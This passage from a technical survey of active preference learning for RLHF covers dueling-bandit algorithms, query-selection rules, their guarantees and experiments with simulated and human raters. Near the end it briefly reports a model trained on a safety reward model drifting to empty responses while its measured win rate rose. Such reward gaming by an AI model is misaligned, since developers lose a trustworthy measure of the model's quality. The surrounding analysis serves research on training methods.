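The "best" arm also has several definitions. A Condorcet winner beats every other arm in more than half of votes, and a Borda winner has the highest average win rate. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (Wu and Liu, 2016) gives an example where they differ. Arm 1 beats every other arm with probability 0.501, while arm 2 loses narrowly to arm 1 but always beats the rest. With 100 arms, arm 2 has an average win rate of 99.5%, yet arm 1 is the Condorcet winner. Under Bradley-Terry, the two definitions always agree. If majorities form a cycle at the top, no Condorcet winner exists. *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) instead looks for a Copeland winner, an arm that beats the most others. One always exists, though in a three-way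 cycle all three arms qualify.

Cycles can even reduce the number of duels needed to find a Condorcet winner. To rule out an arm, an algorithm only has to show that it loses to some other arm, which need not be the winner. Suppose the winner beats a particular arm in 51% of votes. Confirming that takes on the order of 1/0.01², or 10,000, duels. If another arm beats it in 90% of votes, finding that opponent among 100 arms takes on the order of 600 duels. Once the algorithm has found it, about 1/0.4², or 6, duels are enough to confirm the loss. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, built an algorithm that looks for such opponents and proved that its number of duels is optimal up to logarithmic factors. It can need fewer duels than an earlier method by a factor as large as the number of arms, and it assumes only that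 a Condorcet winner exists. Under Bradley-Terry, looking for other opponents can't save duels in this way, because the winner is always every other arm's strongest opponent.

### Rules for choosing the next pair

The algorithms above ask about whatever remains unsettled. Acquisition functions apply the same idea more generally. Most of them start from a range of score settings that are plausible given the votes so far. Let pₖ be the probability that the first response wins under setting k, and p the average of these probabilities. The entropy of a yes-or-no answer, in bits, is

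h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

It is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and falls to zero as the answer becomes certain. Four common rules are:

- **Predictive entropy:** h(p).
- **Expected information gain:** h(p) − average of h(pₖ).
- **Ensemble disagreement:** the variance of pₖ across several separately trained models.
- **D-optimal design:** log(1 + p(1 − p)v), where p is now the probability at the current best estimate and v is the squared standard error of the score gap.

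Two pairs can both have a predicted probability of 50% for different reasons. Suppose raters have judged the first pair 1,000 times and split evenly. Nobody has judged the second pair, and half of the plausible settings give its first response a 90% chance of winning while the other half give it 10%.

| Rule | Pair with 1,000 votes | New pair |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
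| Expected information gain | 0.0007 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.00025 | 0.16 |
| D-optimal design | 0.001 | 0.79 |

Predictive entropy gives both pairs the same value. If the average for the new pair were 55% instead of 50%, its entropy would be 0.99 bits and the rule would choose the pair with 1,000 votes. Expected information gain avoids this by subtracting the randomness that would remain if the scores were known. For the new pair, h(0.9) and h(0.1) are both 0.47 bits, so the expected gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

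*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) introduced this form of the rule as Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. The gain equals the expected fall in the entropy of the unknown scores. This is hard to compute directly when a model has many parameters, but BALD needs only the entropies of possible answers. The paper applies the rule to preferences by modelling the difference between two latent utilities. The rule assumes that one set of utilities explains the answers and that the noise formula is right. It also accounts for only the next question's gain and not for how the scores will be used, so a question about two terrible responses can rank as high as one about the two leading candidates.

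Ensemble disagreement approximates information gain with less computation, and Christiano and colleagues used it to choose queries in 2017. When the models' predictions differ only slightly, the information gain is close to the variance of those predictions divided by 1.4p(1 − p). If all the models make the same mistake about a pair, however, the variance is zero and the rule gives that pair the lowest priority.

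D-optimal design, a method from the statistics of planned experiments, maximises the determinant of the Fisher information matrix, which minimises the volume of the region of plausible weights. With a linear reward model, let z be the difference between two responses' features and H the information collected so far. The squared standard error v is zᵀH⁻¹z, and the formula above is the increase in the logarithm of the determinant. The related G-optimal design minimises the largest standard error over all pairs. Both depend on earlier answers only through p(1 − p), so a developer willing to guess those probabilities can fix much of the plan in advance.

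Double Thompson sampling, from Wu and Liu, works differently because it is designed to keep regret low. It stores the wins and losses for each pair and repeats these steps:

1. For every pair, draw a plausible win probability at random from the range that its record allows.
2. Among the arms that could still be Copeland winners, take the one that beats the most others in these draws.
3. Draw again for the pairs that include this arm, and choose as its opponent the arm with the highest drawn chance of beating it. Leave out arms that are already known with confidence to beat it.

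Suppose the first arm has two possible opponents, one that has split 1,000 votes evenly with it and one that it has never been compared with. The draw for the familiar opponent will be close to 0.5, while the draw for the new one can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Double Thompson sampling therefore pairs the first arm with the new opponent about 49% of the time, with the familiar one about 26%, and with itself about 25%. An information-seeking rule would choose the new opponent every time.

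Wu and Liu proved that total regret over T duels among K arms grows no faster than K² log T. When a Condorcet winner exists, the bound improves to K log T + K² log log T. They assume that preferences stay the same over time, that the order in which two arms appear has no effect, and that no pair is exactly even. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) allows preferences to change at every step, but compares the algorithm with the best single arm over the whole period, which may not be the best arm at the end.

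### Guarantees for reward models

A developer training a reward model chooses prompts as well as responses. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives a case in which choosing prompts at random fails. There are N prompts with two responses each, and the reward is a weighted sum of two features. On N − 1 of the prompts, the better response's features differ from the worse one's by (1, 0). On the remaining prompt, the difference is (−½, √3/2). The true weights point in the direction (½, √3/2), so the better response's reward is higher by the same amount on every prompt.

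If the developer's random sample misses the rare prompt, the votes inform only the first weight. The best fit then puts all the weight on the first feature, which orders responses correctly on the common prompts but reverses the order on the rare one. With 10,000 prompts and 500 labels, this happens with a probability of at least 90%. Rater error explains little of this, since raters in this construction choose the better response 99.99% of the time. A learner that queried one common prompt and the rare prompt once each would recover the true weights exactly if both answers were right.

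The failure looks severe because Das and colleagues measure a reward model by its loss on the worst prompt. In the example, the random sample leads to the right choice on 9,999 of 10,000 prompts. Worst-prompt loss is more suitable for a developer who worries about rare but serious failures than for one who wants good average quality.

Their algorithm, APO, selects the prompt and pair with the largest standard error √(zᵀH⁻¹z). They prove that the worst-prompt loss after T labels is at most of order d√(κ/T), ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the size of the weights. d is the number of features, and κ is one divided by the smallest p(1 − p) that the allowed weights can produce. The proof requires Bradley-Terry answers, one reward that is linear in known features, and limits on the size of the weights and features. Because κ can grow exponentially with the size of the weights,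 the bound can be very loose. In the example with 10,000 prompts, κ is about 100 million, so d√(κ/T) is about 900 after 500 labels, even though no policy could lose more than 9.2. The theorem therefore does not prove that APO succeeds on this example with the same budget, although the example does prove that random prompts can fail.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that rules such as APO's consider only how uncertain a gap is. If the estimated gap is 3 with a margin of error of 1.5, the sign is already clear. A gap of 0.2 with a margin of 0.5 is more precise, but the better response could be either one. Their greedy rule asks about the pair with the largest value of

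margin of error − |estimated gap|

which is −1.5 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second. The goal is to put every pair in the right order, and the difficulty of a particular set of pairs depends on the quantity

ρ* = min over plans of max over pairs of (squared standard error per answer / gap²)

where a plan is a division of the answers among the pairs. Zhao and Jun prove that a more elaborate version of their method, which plans its questions in rounds, needs a number of labels whose main term is ρ* times logarithmic factors, plus the cost of an initial round. Earlier guarantees covered only the worst case and did not improve when most pairs were easy.

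For 100 pairs that share no features, 99 of them with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1, ρ* is about 900. Measuring every gap equally precisely gives a corresponding value of about 51,000, because it puts as much effort into each easy pair as into the hard one. More than two fifths of the 900 comes from the pair with a gap of 0.1, where choosing the wrong response would lose only 0.1 in reward. Getting every order right can therefore take many comparisons that a developer who only wants good responses doesn't need.

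Zhao and Jun also prove that no method that is reliable on all such problems can do much better than ρ*. Again ignoring logarithmic factors, their main term differs from this limit by a factor of about 1.2 if true gaps are at most 2, about 7 if they are at most 4, and about 2,750 if they are at most 10. The theory assumes that one linear utility produced all the answers and that no pair is exactly tied. The version that works in rounds also needs a known lower limit on p(1 − p). It ends by asking raters about all the chosen pairs again, because its confidence formula is valid only if the choice of pairs does not depend on the answers used in the final fit. The second answers must be independent of the first, which they would not be if the same rater simply remembered an earlier choice.

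### Large reward ranges

The exponential factors in these results come from the flat ends of the logistic curve. They matter most in online RLHF, where the developer repeatedly collects votes on the current model's responses, refits the reward and updates the model. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that many online methods compare a response from the current model with one from the original model. As the current model improves, the original model's responses lose almost every time, so the votes give little information about which of the new responses is best.

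Suppose responses A and B score 8 and 7 points above the original model's response, so they beat it in 99.97% and 99.91% of votes. Estimating the gap between A and B with a standard error of 0.5 takes about 20 answers if raters compare them directly, but about 33,000 if raters compare each with the original response. The larger number almost triples for each additional point that both A and B score above the original.

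Chen and colleagues' method, SE-POPO, avoids this by replacing the opponent in stages. Within a stage, each new response is compared with one from a fixed version of the model, and the improved model becomes the opponent for the next stage. To encourage exploration, earlier methods add a bonus for responses whose reward might be high, whereas SE-POPO adds one for responses that might have a high probability of beating the current opponent. As long as a response is at most 1 point better than its opponent, a small shortfall in win probability implies a limited shortfall in reward. The required number of labels then grows as a power of the reward range instead of exponentially. The proof assumes that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model and that all raters share the same bounded reward.

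A bonus for uncertain responses can also fail when both responses come from the current model. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show this with three responses, where a₀ has a reward of 1 and a₁ and a₂ have a reward of 0. If early rounds miss a₀, one existing algorithm gives high bonuses to a₁ and a₂ because their gaps to a₀ are uncertain. It then compares a₁ with a₂, which does not reduce that uncertainty. With at least 16% probability, the model performs poorly for up to ½exp(r_max/β) rounds, where r_max is the largest allowed reward and β is the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. For r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current model with one from the previous version, and their bound on total regret has no exponential terms.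 Their proof covers only a fixed list of responses without prompts.

Other results suggest that online RLHF may need no exploration bonus. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) covers methods that follow the current best estimate, for Bradley-Terry and for more general preferences. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, the total regret of such a method stays below a constant however long training runs. Those conditions imply that any nonzero loss must exceed some minimum size. The penalty in RLHF helps because it prevents the model from abandoning any response completely. If rewards lie between −B and B and the penalty has weight β, a response keeps at least a fraction exp(−2B/β) of its original probability. With B = 1 and β = 0.2, that minimum is about 1 in 22,000, so raters might wait a very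 long time to see a good response that the model had wrongly marked down.

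## Experiments with simulated raters on language model outputs

The guarantees for adaptive queries depend on assumptions that a large reward model satisfies only roughly, such as a reward that is linear in known features. Experiments are therefore needed to test whether active selection reduces the number of labels required on real language model outputs. Comparing half a dozen selection rules, with enough repeats to average out random variation, can take hundreds of thousands of answers, and few researchers can pay people for that many.

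The experiments below therefore use a cheaper source of answers, either a stored dataset or a simulated rater. In a stored dataset, people have compared all the pairs in advance, and the algorithm receives each answer only when it queries that pair. A simulated rater is either a reward model trained on human votes or a language model instructed to act as a judge. It can judge any pair, including responses that did not exist when the experiment began, whereas a stored dataset is limited to the pairs it contains.

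The second option matters because selecting from a fixed pool is a different problem from selecting during training. With a fixed pool, the algorithm picks from responses written in advance. During training, the language model that learns from the votes also writes the responses, so the available comparisons change as it improves.

### Selecting from a fixed pool

In 2022 Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving chose comparisons for a reward model by expected information gain, the rule known as BALD, and found no benefit over random selection. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) attributed this to redundancy among the chosen comparisons. The paper's own pool held about 93,000 human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts, but covered only about 14,000 posts. A reward model that is uncertain about one pair of summaries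 is likely to be uncertain about other pairs for the same post. Because developers collect labels in batches, BALD scores every pair before any label in the batch arrives. It can then pick several similar pairs, even though labelling one would have removed much of the uncertainty about the others. Only about 70% of the prompts in a typical BALD batch were distinct.

Their method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for variety:

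value of a pair = expected information gain + β × novelty of its prompt

The number β sets the weight of the bonus. A prompt's novelty is high when it is far from its neighbours in the language model's internal representation, and falls when the algorithm picks a nearby prompt. Within a batch, BAL-PM recalculates only the novelty term, which takes little computation.

Melo and colleagues trained a reward model consisting of an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters. They measured the probability the reward model assigned to people's choices in about 51,000 held-out comparisons. BAL-PM matched random selection with 33% fewer labels, while BALD again saved none. On summaries of news articles, which were not in the training data, BAL-PM saved 68% of labels and BALD also beat random selection, though this test had only 2,284 comparisons. With base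 models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, BAL-PM's saving on Reddit posts stayed between 31% and 33%. BALD still did not help with these larger models, so its earlier failure was probably not caused by the size of the base model.

Zhao and Jun tested their greedy rule, which favours pairs whose better response is still in doubt, on stored human labels from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. They fitted a linear reward to features from Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, and asked for 50 labels at a time. Over 50 runs, the greedy rule predicted held-out choices more accurately than random selection and four active rules. It uses the information behind both D-optimal design and uncertainty sampling, which picks the pair with the smallest estimated gap in reward. D-optimal design did well early but then stopped improving, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and almost caught up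 with the greedy rule.

Another experiment tested whether the fitted rewards could pick good responses. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, generated eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Each fitted reward selected one response per prompt, and two larger reward models scored the selections. The greedy rule outperformed all five alternatives at three labelling budgets, but some of the confidence intervals for its lead include zero. Its lead over D-optimal design was among the smaller.

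A separate simulation tested the more elaborate method, in which questions are planned in rounds. Zhao and Jun created 60 pairs with large gaps and 40 with very small ones, and counted the pairs whose estimated gap exceeded its estimated margin of error. Their method had the highest count after about 10,000 and after 20,000 labels. Uncertainty sampling had a far lower count because it kept selecting the hard pairs, which all differed in much the same way, so its labels gave little information about the others. This measure favours a method designed to distinguish gaps from zero. The tested version also reuses all its labels in the final fit, whereas the proof requires asking the questions again.

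A more accurate reward model does not guarantee a better language model, and data that suit one may not suit the other. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested rules for selecting response pairs on both kinds of training. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 open-weight models wrote one response each, and each rule picked two to compare. A language model acting as judge scored both from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the response with the higher average counted as preferred. The researchers then trained the 8-billion-parameter model Tulu 3 on each rule's data, once with DPO and once as a reward model.

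The table gives the gains over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1. The DPO column averages four benchmarks, and the reward model column comes from RewardBench 2. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the DPO column and 0.02 in the reward model column as noise.

| Rule for choosing the pair | Responses judged per prompt | Gain with DPO | Gain as reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
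| Random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain pair (InfoMax) | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Probable best against probable worst (DRTS) | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| Largest plausible gap (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best against worst of all 30 | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| Qwen 3 32B against Qwen 3 0.6B | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

For DPO, picking the most uncertain pair was worse than picking at random. Double Thompson sampling also fell short, because it picks two good responses, so the rejected one is almost as good as the chosen one. The two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, select for large gaps in quality, and both more than doubled the gain from random pairs. With these rules, 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons gave a better model than 60,000 random ones. More than half of DRTS's advantage comes from one benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, but without it the average gain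 would still be 0.083, against 0.036 for random pairs.

The last row of the table suggests a different explanation for this saving. The rule in that row does not query the judge. It assumes that the larger Qwen model's response is better, and it has the highest DPO score. Much of what DRTS and DeltaUCB gain with DPO therefore probably comes from the contrast between strong and weak responses, and less from what the judge's answers reveal about preferences. The result also depends on the training algorithm. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random pairs did much better, though only with large datasets.

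The differences were smaller for reward models, which have to learn the preferences themselves. The rule without a judge did far worse than random selection, and the difference between InfoMax and random selection was within the noise. Matching the score of the complete dataset took about 40,000 comparisons, roughly a third fewer than the full set, which is similar to the reduction with BAL-PM. These reductions apply only to judgements, because the pipeline generates 30 responses to every prompt and uses two.

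Another way to reduce labelling is to use the language model's own predictions as labels for easy comparisons. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, Ji, He and Gu (2024) requested a label only when the model's prediction of which response was better was uncertain, and otherwise used that prediction as the label. With a dataset of about 62,000 comparisons and a 7-billion-parameter model, they matched the performance of ordinary DPO with about half the queries. Ordinary DPO used every label, so this comparison alone cannot show that the chosen half was better than a random half would have been.

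### Selecting while the language model learns

In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) selected pairs of responses for comparison while training a reward model. Gemini Nano, a small Google model, wrote 100 responses to each prompt, a selection rule picked two, and a simulated rater built on the larger Gemini Pro chose between them. They updated the reward model after every 32 of the rater's choices but left the language model unchanged. To measure progress, they had the reward model pick the best of 100 responses to new prompts, and the simulated rater compared these with ordinary responses.

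Double Thompson sampling performed as well with about 3,000 queries as random selection did with 30,000. Choosing responses by predicted reward, without measuring uncertainty, took far more queries to reach that level. Picking the pair with the most variable predictions worked very well at first and then fell far behind, perhaps because it kept selecting responses that were uncertain but clearly not the best. The tenfold difference may overstate the benefit of active selection, because each reward model trained only on its latest 3,200 answers. A model trained on all 30,000 answers to random queries might have done better.

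Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, let the language model learn as well. They trained Gemma 9B, an open-weight model from Google, on up to 200,000 prompts with one label each. The simulated rater was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. Their method repeats these steps:

1. Take 64 new prompts and have the current language model write sixteen responses to each.
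2. Have each of 100 ensemble members predict the choice probability for all 120 possible pairs of responses to a prompt.
3. Send the simulated rater the pair whose predicted probability varies most across the ensemble.
4. Update the reward model with the 64 answers, and then update each ensemble member.
5. Adjust the language model towards responses that the reward model prefers.

The ensemble members share the body of the reward model and differ only in small networks on top, so together they add less than 5% to its size. Each member combines a trained network with a fixed random one, which helps keep their predictions different where there is little data. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. Before any training, the predictions varied most for the pair "positive" and "Neutral", and least for "Positive." and "Positive sentiment."

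Asghari and colleagues measured success as the probability that the simulated rater prefers the trained model's response to the starting model's, averaged over 1,000 held-out prompts. They compared their method with offline RLHF, which collects every label on responses from the starting model, then fits a reward model, then trains the language model. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched offline RLHF with 200,000.

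### How much of the gain comes from selection

The tenfold saving is for the full method, which differs from offline RLHF in more than its choice of questions. Asghari and colleagues also tested two intermediate versions. Periodic RLHF retrains both models from scratch after every 25,600 labels, then collects labels on responses from the improved language model. Online RLHF updates both models after every 64 labels, as the full method does, but sends the rater a random pair from the sixteen responses.

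Comparing the full method with online RLHF nearly isolates the effect of choosing uncertain pairs. The reward models differ slightly in their final layers, but the researchers found that the more complex layers did not help the other versions. Their curves show that periodic and online RLHF both do much better than offline RLHF, and that choosing uncertain pairs raises the win rate further. The Salt's newsletter article *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP* likewise concludes that the simpler versions help but do not match the full method. The researchers report the number of labels saved only for the two gains combined, so selection accounts for an unknown part of the tenfold saving.

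Some of the rest may be unrelated to fresh responses too. Online training often collapsed after a while, and Asghari and colleagues prevented this with an "affirmative nudge", a small positive number added to every training signal for the language model. Their online versions also trained the language model on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen responses. The offline version had no nudge and trained the language model on random pairs. Neither technique requires extra labels, so a developer training offline could try both.

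The paper's figure of 1,000 is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted a curve to the win rate w after n labels,

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

with separate values of a and b for each method. According to these curves, their method with 1 million labels would match offline RLHF with 1 billion, which is 5,000 times as many labels as the experiment had prompts. The formula also assumes that every method approaches a 100% win rate if it gets enough labels. A saving of 10 at 20,000 labels and 1,000 at 1 million implies that b is about 2.2 times as large for the new method as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.5, the saving at 1 million labels would be about 70.

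### Online DPO with random pairs

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found almost no benefit from active selection in online DPO, where the language model trains directly on votes about its own latest responses. The experiments used four open-weight models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, and 10,000 examples for each of three tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions. The simulated raters were three reward models of varying quality and three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.

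Their active method first picks the prompts on which the language model's responses are least predictable. From these it takes the response pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward, the score that DPO derives from how far training has changed each response's probability. The table shows five of their 27 combinations of model, judge and task. Win rates are against the starting model, as scored by the same judge that supplied the labels. The accuracy columns give the change in percentage points on seven standard benchmarks. All figures are averages over a few runs, usually three.

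| Model, judge and task | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy, random | Accuracy, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-5, instructions | 0.547 | 0.490 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-5-mini, harmlessness | 0.851 | 0.664 | +0.48 | +0.71 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Skywork, harmlessness | 0.609 | 0.615 | +1.18 | +0.29 |
| Gemma-2B, DeBERTa, harmlessness | 0.789 | 0.974 | −12.35 | −0.39 |
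| Llama-3.2-3B, DeBERTa, instructions | 0.807 | 0.439 | +1.11 | −9.42 |

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 combinations, including all six with a GPT-5 judge. A cycle of selecting pairs, labelling them and updating the model took 181 seconds with active selection, 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds with random selection. The extra time is hard to justify when a reward model supplies the labels almost for free. A developer who pays people to label every batch might accept three more minutes of computing per cycle, but only if active selection reduced the number of labels needed.

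Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may help in runs that are prone to collapse, where the model learns to score well with the judge but loses its general abilities. For Gemma-2B on harmlessness, average accuracy fell sharply with two of the judges under random selection and hardly at all under active selection. The benefit looks less dependable when the other tasks are considered. Average accuracy fell by more than 9 points in six combinations with random selection and in three with active selection. In one of those three (the last row of the table), random selection was stable. With so few runs per combination, a single collapse can produce an average loss of this size.

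### Why the two experiments disagree

| | Asghari and colleagues | Oh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Gemma, 9 billion parameters | Four models, 1.7 to 7 billion |
| Data | Up to 200,000 labels | 10,000 examples per task |
| Separate reward model | Yes, updated after every batch | No |
| Selection rule | Most disagreement in an ensemble | Unpredictable responses, then largest implicit gap |
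| Prompts | One question for every prompt | The rule also selects prompts |
| Baseline for the main result | Offline RLHF | Online DPO with random pairs |

Part of the disagreement comes from the baselines. Online DPO with random pairs already benefits from fresh responses, which account for some of the tenfold saving over offline RLHF. Only the smaller result, that uncertain pairs did better than random pairs within online RLHF, conflicts with the findings of Oh and colleagues.

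The selection rules may explain much of what remains, because they select for nearly opposite things. Disagreement in an ensemble is a sign of epistemic uncertainty. A model's responses can be unpredictable simply because an answer can be phrased well in many ways. A large implicit gap means that the model already assigns a much higher implicit reward to one response than to the other. If the gap puts the log-odds at 4 and the judge agrees, the judge's answer has about 4% of the weight in the gradient that it would have for an evenly matched pair. A rule that selects large implicit gaps also can't distinguish between pairs at the start of training, since the implicit reward of every response is zero until the model has changed. DRTS and DeltaUCB also look for large gaps, but they estimate them with a separate reward model and choose among responses from 30 different models. Oh and colleagues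 tested only one active rule and list this among their limitations.

The separate reward model is another plausible cause. In DPO, a label trains the language model on the two responses the judge compared. With a reward model, the same label changes the scores of many other responses, and the language model can learn from all of them without further labels, so an informative label has more effect. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the language model without a reward model, and their best version improved only somewhat on offline RLHF. An ensemble might not be enough to fix online DPO, since InfoMax did worse than random selection when Melikidze and colleagues used the data it selected for ordinary DPO.

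Model size is a weaker explanation. Oh and colleagues suggest that modern models learn so much in pretraining that selection adds little. If so, stronger models should gain less, but the clear gain appeared at 9 billion parameters and not at 7 billion or below. The amount of data could matter more, if an ensemble needs many labels before its disagreements become informative. Running both selection rules with the same language model, reward model and simulated rater would separate these explanations. Neither experiment included models with 70 billion parameters or more.

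### What simulated raters cannot show

The simulated rater of Asghari and colleagues gives each response a single score and draws its choice from the Bradley-Terry formula. The scores come from a much larger model than the reward model that learns from these choices, so they can be hard to imitate. But the reward model uses the same formula, so it always assumes the right form of noise, and because each response has a single score, the underlying preferences cannot form a cycle. The experiment therefore shows how well active selection works when the Bradley-Terry assumptions hold, but does not test what happens when they fail.

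Random answers are also a poor substitute for a group of people. In the simulator of Dwaracherla and colleagues, asking the same question twice gives the same answer only 62% of the time on average, about as often as if the better response won 75% of votes. They interpret this as disagreement between raters, since one person would seldom be so inconsistent. But a real rater who likes short responses will favour them across many questions. The simulator draws each answer independently from the same average preference, so it contains no individual tastes that an algorithm could learn or that could skew its results.

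The simulators predict even average human preferences imperfectly. The one from 2024 agrees with about 75% of the human choices in its test data. Not all of the disagreement is the simulator's error, because human labellers in comparable datasets agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time, according to Melo and colleagues. In both Google experiments, the same simulated rater supplies the labels and measures the final win rate, so a language model scores higher if it learns a bias that the rater has and people do not.

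Oh and colleagues recorded an extreme case of this. They trained Gemma-2B on labels from Beaver, a reward model built for safety, and sampled sixteen responses at intervals. The average length fell from 206 characters to 59 after 200 training steps, and by step 500 every response was empty. Meanwhile, the win rate measured with Beaver rose from 0.50 to more than 0.70.

Language-model judges can also hide cycles. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the judge scores each response separately and the response with the higher average score wins, so the judge's preferences among three responses can't form a cycle, even if people's would.

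With stored human labels, experiments don't need an artificial formula to generate answers, but there is normally only one label per pair. Zhao and Jun point out that, in their own data, this label is a single draw of the label noise. An algorithm that repeats a question gets the same answer, even if the person would have answered differently the second time.

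## Experiments in which people answer the queries

Researchers have tested active selection with people far less often than with simulated raters, and on a much smaller scale. Asghari and colleagues drew up to 200,000 answers from their simulated rater in a single run. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) put 30 questions each to groups of 15 and 12 people. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Bıyık (2026) used human answers that others had already collected. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had about 240,000 real votes, but used simulated votes to estimate how many votes their selection rule saved.

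| Test | Who answered | Queries | Baseline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | Contractors, and an author for two tasks | 700 per robot task, 5,500 per Atari game | No random selection with people | Most tasks learned, benefit of selection unknown |
| Bıyık and colleagues | 15 people for two simulations, 12 for a real robot | 30 per person | Another active rule | Easier questions and better-liked behaviour |
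| Zhou and Bıyık | Crowd workers, number not given | 60 per run by default | Random selection | No gain |
| Chiang and colleagues | About 90,000 website users | 240,000 votes | Random selection, with simulated votes | 35% fewer votes for win rates, 5% fewer for scores |

Only one of the four experiments compares active with random selection on human answers, and it concerns simulated robots. For language model outputs, the closest evidence comes from replays of stored human labels, such as the one in which BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection. A replay leaves out any effect that selection has on the rater. The raters had answered before the algorithm chose any pairs, so it could not slow them down or make them careless by choosing a long run of difficult ones.

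### Ensemble disagreement

In the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the algorithm drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed and sent people the pairs on which three reward models disagreed most. Human answers were usually slightly less useful than those of a simulated rater that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. On the robot tasks, human answers ranged from half as efficient to equally efficient, except on one task where people did better. On most Atari games, human answers often gave results comparable to those from 40% fewer simulated answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest that possible reasons are mistakes, inconsistency between contractors, and the contractors' uneven pace of work, which could concentrate the labels on a narrow range of situations.

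Every run with human answers used disagreement to choose the queries, with only one run per task. The comparison with random queries used simulated answers, averaged over five runs for each robot task and three for each game, and disagreement made performance worse on some of these tasks. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people's answers would have been more useful with queries chosen by disagreement than with random ones.

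In the same set of simulated tests, the reward model learned only part of the true reward when all the queries came from the beginning of training. On Pong, the resulting player sometimes avoided losing points but never tried to score, which led to extremely long rallies. This agrees with the later language model experiments, where labels on fresh responses brought a large gain even without active selection.

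### Uncertain questions can be hard to answer

Bıyık and colleagues showed that volume removal, then a popular rule for teaching robots, can favour pairs that people can hardly tell apart. The rule tries to eliminate as many candidate reward functions as possible with each answer. With two options, it picks the pair with the largest value of

2p(1 − p)

where p is the probability of choosing the first option, averaged over the plausible reward functions. This puts pairs in the same order as predictive entropy does. The maximum is 0.5, at p = 0.5, and two identical clips always reach it. A perfect optimiser could therefore keep asking people to choose between a clip and itself. In practice the rule works because the optimiser usually stops at some other pair, but that pair may still be very close. To find out how fast a robot should reach for a plate, for example, the rule might ask whether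 someone prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second.

Expected information gain does not have this flaw, because it subtracts the person's own uncertainty. Suppose a person would be certain to choose the first clip under half of the plausible reward functions and the second clip under the other half. Volume removal scores this question 0.5, the same as a question with two identical clips, whereas information gain scores it 1 bit and the identical clips zero.

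The user study compared these two rules on a driving simulation, a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and a real Fetch robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order and without knowing which rule had produced each question. After each question, they rated, on a seven-point scale, how easy it was to choose and reported whether they could tell the options apart.

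Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three settings (p < 0.005). Volume removal produced several pairs that they could not distinguish. Information gain largely avoided this, and the difference was statistically significant in the two simulations. At the end of each simulation, participants also watched two clips, one for each rule, showing behaviour optimised for the reward learned from 15 answers. They preferred the information-gain clip (p < 0.05). *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes a user study with the same tasks and the same 15 questions per rule, so it is probably not independent confirmation.

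Both rules are active, so the study doesn't show whether people would have done just as well with random pairs. Bıyık and colleagues tested random pairs only with simulated users, who gave slightly more wrong answers to them than to information-gain pairs, and more still to volume-removal pairs. The participants may also have been more consistent than ordinary raters, because they first ranked a list of features to settle their own preferences.

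Another way to handle close pairs is to let people answer "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry formula with a threshold δ, the smallest difference a person can perceive:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ − (sA − sB)))

The formula for B is the same with the scores swapped, and the remaining probability goes to "about equal". With δ = 1, the probability of that answer is 46% when the scores are the same and 22% when they differ by 2. Simulated users made fewer wrong choices when they had this option, but the study with people did not offer it.

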